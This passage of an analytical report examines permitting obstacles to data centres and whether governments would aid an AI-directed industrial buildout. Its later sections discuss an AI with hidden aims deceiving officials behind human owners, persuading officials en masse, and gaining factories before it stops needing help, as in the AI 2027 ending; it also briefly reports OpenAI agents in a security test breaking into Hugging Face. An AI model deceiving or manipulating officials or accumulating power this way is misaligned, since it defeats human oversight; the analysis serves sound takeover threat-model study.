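A state can block many sites at once by withholding grid connections. In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for data centres, although it had long attracted developers with cheap land and light regulation. The queue of large customers there had more than tripled during 2025. Texas had already tried to filter out speculative requests with a 2025 law that makes customers of 75 MW or more pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. The pause could help serious builders later if officials use it to clear the queue, but while it lasts, a company that has its land and federal permits still cannot connect to the grid. FERC has little power to intervene, because most of Texas runs on a separate grid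 where the commission does not set rates.

Opinion polls suggest that resistance extends beyond a few towns. In a national poll that the news site Heatmap published in September 2025, 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby, fewer than would welcome a gas plant or a wind farm. Anger over data centres and rising electricity prices then helped Democrats in the campaigns for the November 2026 elections, according to *Sněmovna USA schválila zákon, který urychlí povolování energetiky*, a report by the Czech news site iDNES.cz. The Trump administration has said that the Act will allow more data centres, but AP noted that Trump did not mention them at the signing.

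### Faster approval in the EU and China

The European Union sets permitting deadlines for national authorities. Under its 2023 renewable-energy directive, governments must designate areas where they expect wind and solar projects to do little environmental harm, and authorities must decide on projects there within one year on land or two years at sea. A 2024 law sets limits of nine to twelve months for permitting strategic factories that make clean-energy equipment. These laws speed up power supply and manufacturing more than data centres. In April 2025, the European Commission promised a Cloud and AI Development Act for data centres, as part of a plan to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The member states still issue the permits, and some have made it easier to start construction early, as Germany did with section 8a.

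European grid operators have also turned data centres away. Ireland's effectively stopped accepting new ones around Dublin after 2021. In December 2025 the Irish regulator replaced that policy with a requirement that new data centres provide generation or storage to match their demand, much like the conditions American states may now set.

China steers construction by region. Its "East Data, West Computing" programme, launched in 2022, names eight computing hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheap land and plentiful wind and solar power. Large projects anywhere must pass an energy-saving review before construction, and a 2024 national plan called for new data centres in the hubs to get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources by the end of 2025. Local governments can prepare land, power and permits in advance, as Shanghai did for Tesla, but a company wanting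 to build a large data centre outside the hubs has no comparable claim to their help.

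## Whether governments would help an AI-directed buildout

At Tesla, xAI and the wartime Army, people managed design, purchasing and the building site. In an AI-directed buildout, AI systems would do most of that work, and some forecasters expect governments to remove regulatory obstacles for them. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes the United States and China setting up special economic zones where robot factories can be built without the usual red tape.

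The argument that such a buildout could expect the help that past record-speed projects had depends on five claims:

1. Approvals would still delay a build after AI has shortened the engineering.
2. Governments would want to help.
3. They could help at many sites and in many jurisdictions.
4. The help would last as long as the buildout needed it.
5. Help given to human owners would carry over to an AI pursuing its own aims.

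Only the first four claims need to be true if the company stays in control of its AI. The fifth matters if the AI has aims its owners do not share. Even if each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be only about one in three.

### Whether approvals would still hold up the work

In the worked schedule at the start, faster engineering made a 12-month approval matter more if equipment also came sooner, and not at all if it didn't. Both results assumed the approval still took 12 months. AI might shorten it, because officials and applicants spend much of that time reading, sorting and writing, some of which AI can do.

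Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI*, a presentation on a set of tools for federal environmental reviews, gives the widest set of results. One tool sorts public comments by topic, another searches more than 140,000 old review documents, and a third drafts parts of new ones. In England, the councils around Cambridge tried a tool that summarises comments on planning documents, according to Local Government Lawyer's *New AI planning tool summarised thousands of public consultation pages in minutes*.

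Nuclear engineers have tested AI on licensing documents. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Idaho National Laboratory in which a Microsoft tool wrote one chapter of the safety case for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. The Department of Energy (2026) reports a separate trial in which a tool from the company Everstar turned an existing safety analysis into a 208-page chapter of a licence application.

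| Task | Reported saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting comments on US environmental reviews | 94% of the time, on average | More than ten real cases |
| Searching earlier reviews | About 50% | Test users |
| Drafting sections of a full impact statement | Up to about 15% | Assessment by 19 experts |
| Summarising three English consultations | 16 minutes instead of more than three days | The councils' own trial |
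| Drafting a chapter of a nuclear safety case | About 50% of the effort | Reviewers' estimate |
| Converting a safety analysis into a licence chapter | One day instead of four to six weeks | One document, before expert review |

In the PermitAI trials, the saving was largest for sorting comments and smallest for drafting. Suppose a full environmental impact statement takes 26 months, about the 2024 median, with two spent on sorting comments, four on research, eight on drafting and twelve on everything else. Savings of 94%, 50% and 15% on the first three tasks would cut the total by about five months, to 21. A large builder would benefit more from the time saved than from the labour saved, since a full statement usually costs only $100,000 to $1 million (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 2024).

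Experts also have to check what the tools write. In the Idaho trial, safety analysts found that the draft described emergency cooling and boric-acid systems the reactor did not have, and gave an output of 600 megawatts for a test facility that can host at most 20. They still estimated that the draft would halve the work, but nobody timed them finishing it. The tool ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and newer models did better in the same study. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that an expert judged Everstar's chapter to be of first-draft quality, though the tool sometimes confused a reactor's safety limits with its normal operating ranges.

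AI might save more time in the exchanges between applicant and regulator. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, analysed more than 1,200 documents from applications for advanced reactors and found that 95% of the exchanges raised no issue that blocked approval. He calculates that if AI agents settled those exchanges, a licence could take 15 months instead of the seven years that the reactor developer NuScale needed. He cites no reactor that has been licensed this way. He also claims a 65% cut in time, but going from seven years to 15 months would be an 82% cut, so the two figures must have different baselines.

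The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has an AI assistant that checks applications for completeness and compares them with earlier ones. Nakanishi, a branch chief at the commission, insists in the presentation *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* that a person stay in charge of the review. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) reports that the commission has cut up to eight months from construction permitting by carrying out several reviews in parallel, without any change in regulations.

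Opponents can use AI too. A resident can now have it scan every planning notice within three miles and object to all of them, according to Peters in *Drowning in AI tide*, and one AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single application in Manchester. English planners must consider every objection, even if it cites a court case that does not exist, according to RTPI's *Are we consulting with people*. Haycock (2026) explains in *AI In Planning Casework* that planners can summarise objections with AI, but must still supply the originals in cases before the national Planning Inspectorate. If the summary misses a serious point, the objector may have grounds for a lawsuit.

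*AI is entering federal permitting* reports that PermitAI does not record which old reviews lost in court, so an official using it to draft a new review could borrow from one that a judge had rejected.

Mass comments may also influence the decision itself. In June 2025 the air pollution board for greater Los Angeles voted 7–5 against fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 messages through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-written advocacy letters. The board's staff contacted a small sample of the senders, and three of the five who replied knew nothing about their message, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The headline overstates the evidence, because CiviClick has not explained how it used AI and the federal government had also threatened to sue the board.

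Even if AI did all the paperwork instantly, some steps would keep their own pace:

| Step | What AI can shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment | Sorting and answering comments | The legal minimum, such as 30 days for a major US air permit |
| Hearing | Preparing evidence | Public notice, and people's availability |
| Council vote | Drafting the proposal | The meeting calendar, and winning a majority |
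| Wildlife survey | Identifying species | Waiting for the season when the animals are active |
| Lawsuit | Research and drafting | Each side's right to reply, the judge's workload and appeals |
| Inspection | Checking drawings | Finishing the work to be inspected |

Approvals would therefore probably still delay a fast build where these steps apply and the equipment arrives on time. But how long the steps take depends mostly on what governments want, because legislatures can shorten most of them. Germany, for example, cut public inspection to four days for some gas terminals.

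### Whether governments would want to help

Kokotajlo argues that competition between states would put governments under enormous pressure to allow an AI-directed buildout, because the first country to build a robot economy would gain large economic and military advantages. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an account of his views, compares the buildout to wartime, when governments redirected civilian factories to military goods. At first, AI systems might coach unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone.

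In *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate that AI directing human workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and that fully automated robot factories could then build copies of themselves about once a year. These are estimates of what technology would allow, so a country would get that growth only if its government permitted it.

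Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States had enough natural gas to power the largest AI data centres if it loosened its environmental and permitting rules, and that national security justified doing so. Federal policy has since moved in that direction, with the energy emergency of 2025 and faster procedures for data centres. *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a policy proposal, would go further by having the federal government speed up data centre construction and share the cost of the centres' power supply in chosen regions. These regions would be a more modest version of the zones imagined in *AI 2027*.

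Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower process. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people and institutions take decades to absorb a powerful technology, as factories did with electric motors, and that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The nuclear trials fit that view, since each kept an expert to check the output. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic head Dario Amodei also lists laws, habits and government behaviour among the limits on what even a very intelligent AI could achieve quickly, though he expects AI to find ways around some of them over time.

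Events in July 2026 gave governments more reason for caution. OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a call for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year.

A government can, however, slow AI model development and still speed up construction. Kokotajlo's team has published its own slowdown scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which a verified deal between the two countries postpones superintelligence until 2040. Growth is still extraordinary, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. An economy growing that fast would need many building permits.

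Local governments helped Tesla and Foxconn largely in exchange for jobs. A plant run by AI and staffed by robots offers few permanent jobs, so its owner would have to offer something else, such as tax revenue or cheaper electricity. The owner might have the most bargaining power early on, while the AI still needs human construction workers.

OpenAI is already meeting resistance in Georgia, where it plans to build a $20 billion data centre in Effingham County. The data centre would cover 1,400 acres and draw 3.2 gigawatts. Senator Raphael Warnock visited the area and called for a statewide moratorium, according to his office's *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium*.

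One willing country with enough land, power and industry could start a very large buildout, and competition gives the United States and China a strong reason to be that country. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is an average across an economy, but governments can move much faster for a single project they want. They did so in Shanghai and Wilhelmshaven, though neither government was asked to let AI direct the work.

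### Help at many sites at once

A builder that needs 20 particular sites is likely to be held up at one or more of them, even if officials usually help. AI could reduce this problem by making applications cheap enough that the builder can apply for more sites than it needs. Suppose a company needs 15 sites, applies for 40, and has a 50% chance at each, independently of the others. It would win approval for 20 on average, and for at least 15 about 96% of the time. It would waste some money on the extra sites but would not depend on any one county.

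The chances of approval in different places are not independent. Refusals can spread from one town to the next, and a state can close its grid to every applicant at once, as Texas did in August 2026. Cheap applications would also flood permit offices, as AI-written objections already do. A permit office could then make applications expensive again by charging large fees, as Texas did for speculative grid requests.

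Special zones avoid much of this by putting many plants under one set of rules. *Establishing Special Compute Zones* argues that choosing a few regions reduces the number of parties who have to agree, and that companies can place training clusters wherever there is power. Zones work less well for a whole industrial economy, which also needs mines, ports, chemical plants and suppliers, many of them outside any zone. Hanford was a single fenced site, but the Manhattan District needed orders to manufacturers all over the country to finish it.

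National governments could probably help many sites, but mainly through legislation and in a limited number of places. Concentrating plants in a few zones also makes it easier for the government to stop them.

### Whether the help would last

The governments that helped the earlier builds kept some power to withdraw that help. Shanghai kept it over Tesla's land, and Brandenburg kept it over the early approvals it gave. A government can also cut off a plant's electricity, which works faster than revoking a permit. These steps become harder to take once the plant is running. Shanghai would owe Tesla compensation, and xAI can argue that the military needs the computing its turbines power.

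Unlike a single factory, a self-expanding buildout would keep needing more land and power. If robot factories doubled every year, as Davidson and Hadshar think possible, each year's new plants would need as much of both as all the existing ones together. Starting from 1 gigawatt, the buildout would need an additional 16 gigawatts in its fifth year, equivalent to five more sites the size of OpenAI's in Georgia, and an additional 128 gigawatts in its eighth.

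A government could therefore stop the growth by approving no more sites, which is much easier politically than closing or seizing a plant that employs people and pays taxes. The owners would still have the plants they had built, and by then the government might depend on what those plants produced.

Help that officials grant hastily may also be easier to overturn. In March 2026 the city council of Kingsland, Georgia, approved rules on where developers could build data centres. The city manager, Lee Spell, had produced the text with ChatGPT, and it referred to a heavy-industry zone that the city's code does not appear to contain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*. Eleven days later, a businessman moved to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres.

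The council had not held a public hearing, which a local environmental group said state law required. Spell has said a hearing may not have been necessary. The city announced that the rules needed more work and left open whether further procedural steps "could have or should have been taken", according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). AI had saved the city days of drafting, but in May the council repealed the rules and stopped accepting data centre applications for 365 days. The businessman had already withdrawn his request.

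Since a buildout can last through several elections, general laws and protected permits would help it more than an official's favour. Even the federal permitting Act of 2026, which restricts the revocation of existing permits, does not require anyone to approve the next site.

### Whom the officials would be helping

Past builds are better evidence for some kinds of AI-directed buildout than for others, depending largely on who controls the AI and what officials know about it.

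| Situation | Who receives the help | Most relevant past builds | What those builds can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company uses AI under human owners | The company | Tesla's three factories, xAI's turbines, Foxconn | Whether officials would mind that AI directs the work |
| A government runs the programme | The government's own agencies | Hanford, Oak Ridge and Wilhelmshaven | Whether the help would continue for years in peacetime |
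| Officials do not know that an AI is setting the direction | On paper, the human owners | None directly | How long officials would go without noticing |
| An AI already holds state power | The AI itself | Hanford, for its shortages of labour and materials | Whether people would obey |

**A company under human owners** is the closest match to the historical record. Officials would deal with a known applicant that wants a factory and can be sued, fined or refused. Help would probably come with deadlines, deposits and taxes, as Tesla's did. Foxconn's experience also applies, because good engineering and quick permits don't create customers for the product.

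A government has the least reason to delay a programme of its own, since it is both the builder and the authority that grants many of the approvals. An early version of such a programme already exists. Idaho National Laboratory and the chip maker Nvidia want to halve the time it takes to develop reactors by using AI to design, license, build and run them, with people in the loop, according to Nuclear News' *INL teams with Nvidia in Prometheus project to accelerate nuclear deployment* (2026). But other agencies can still object, as they did when the Manhattan Project took their supplies, even though it had the President's support in wartime.

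Governments could help an AI-directed buildout without knowing that an AI was directing it. The permits described in earlier sections go to a company or agency and concern land, buildings, emissions and safety. Officials do not normally ask who chose the project or why. In the United States, a licensed engineer generally has to take responsibility for the drawings but does not have to know what the finished plant is for. Help granted to the owners would therefore benefit the AI for as long as both owners and officials believed that the owners were in charge.

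The Manhattan Project is some evidence that officials and suppliers will cooperate without knowing a project's purpose. Hardly any of its suppliers knew what they were working on. But they cooperated because the Army vouched for the project, and secrecy still kept several of them from getting the priority they were due during a gas shortage. A project hidden from the government would have no officials to intervene on its behalf.

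Large plants are also hard to hide. Aerial photographs exposed xAI's turbines in Memphis, although some had been running for months by then. But aerial photographs can't show what an AI intends. Finding that out would require examining the AI and its instructions, which ordinary building inspectors don't do.

If officials discovered the deception, the help could end quickly. Authorities can usually revoke a permit obtained through false statements, and even the protection in the 2026 Act has an exception for serious violations of law. Owners who had lost control of their AI would also have good reason to ask for help stopping it.

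If an AI already held state power, approvals would no longer restrain it, because it would control the offices that issue them. Past builds would then be relevant only to how fast the physical work could go. Even with wartime powers, Hanford took two years from the land order to full power, and DuPont constantly had to replace workers who left. An AI with enough robots would not have that problem, but it would first have needed plants to make them.

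Amodei writes in his essay that an AI whose values match ours would not want to break laws or harm people to go faster, and he treats an AI without such values as a separate problem. An AI with its own aims might still obey the law as long as doing so brought it land and power. Officials who saw only a cooperative applicant with its papers in order could not tell which kind of AI they were dealing with.

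### Dependence on the state as a brake and as a route to control

An AI that needs permits, land and electricity from a government depends on people who can refuse. This arguably makes a takeover less likely. The AI would need large industrial plants to become independent of human labour, these take months or years to build, and each new site gives officials, neighbours and courts another chance to examine the project. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly distinguish what an AI can do from the power people give it, and they think society can limit that power even as AI becomes more capable.

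That safeguard depends on officials checking what they are given, and Kingsland is a poor example of that. ChatGPT also wrote the city's rules on protecting the water supply after a one-sentence request. The water superintendent read them before the council voted, but later said he did not recognise one of the fees and that another was a mistake. Spell told the news site Transformer that every ordinance gets human review.

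Other governments besides Kingsland's also rely on AI. City staff in Everett, Washington, asked ChatGPT which policy questions to consider on tenant protection, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). The Current GA's *The Tide* (2026) reported that Georgia's state government has 500 ChatGPT licences for its employees. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is seeking to build in the state.

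None of these reports contains evidence that ChatGPT steered an official towards approving a data centre. Kingsland's rules were fairly strict. They required large projects to be at least 500 feet from residential land and took their noise limits from another county's draft. The cases do show that some officials pass on AI-written rules without catching the errors, which an AI with an interest in the outcome could exploit.

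Developers already influence officials by meeting and writing to them. DeSmog's *Behind Closed Doors, Georgia County Rewrote Data Center Rules* (2025) reports that in August 2025 a vice-president of the property company Prologis met a Georgia county commissioner who was about to vote on data-centre rules, then wrote to all five commissioners the day before the public hearing. The county did not hold the vote as planned. An AI could correspond this way with every county in the country at once.

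On the second reading, an AI can gain power by depending on the state. An AI that can persuade officials doesn't need to fight the government for land and electricity, because the government will provide both. *AI 2027* has an ending like this, in which leaders grant the zones while they still believe the AI is on their side, and the AI has the factories by the time it no longer needs their help.

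Competition between countries makes it harder for a government to refuse an AI-directed buildout. An American official who doubts the AI's intentions may still approve the next site because China is building, and a Chinese official can reason the same way about the United States. Each government can cut off power to plants on its own territory, but not to plants in the other country. A verified agreement between them would let each turn down a new site without expecting the other to keep building.
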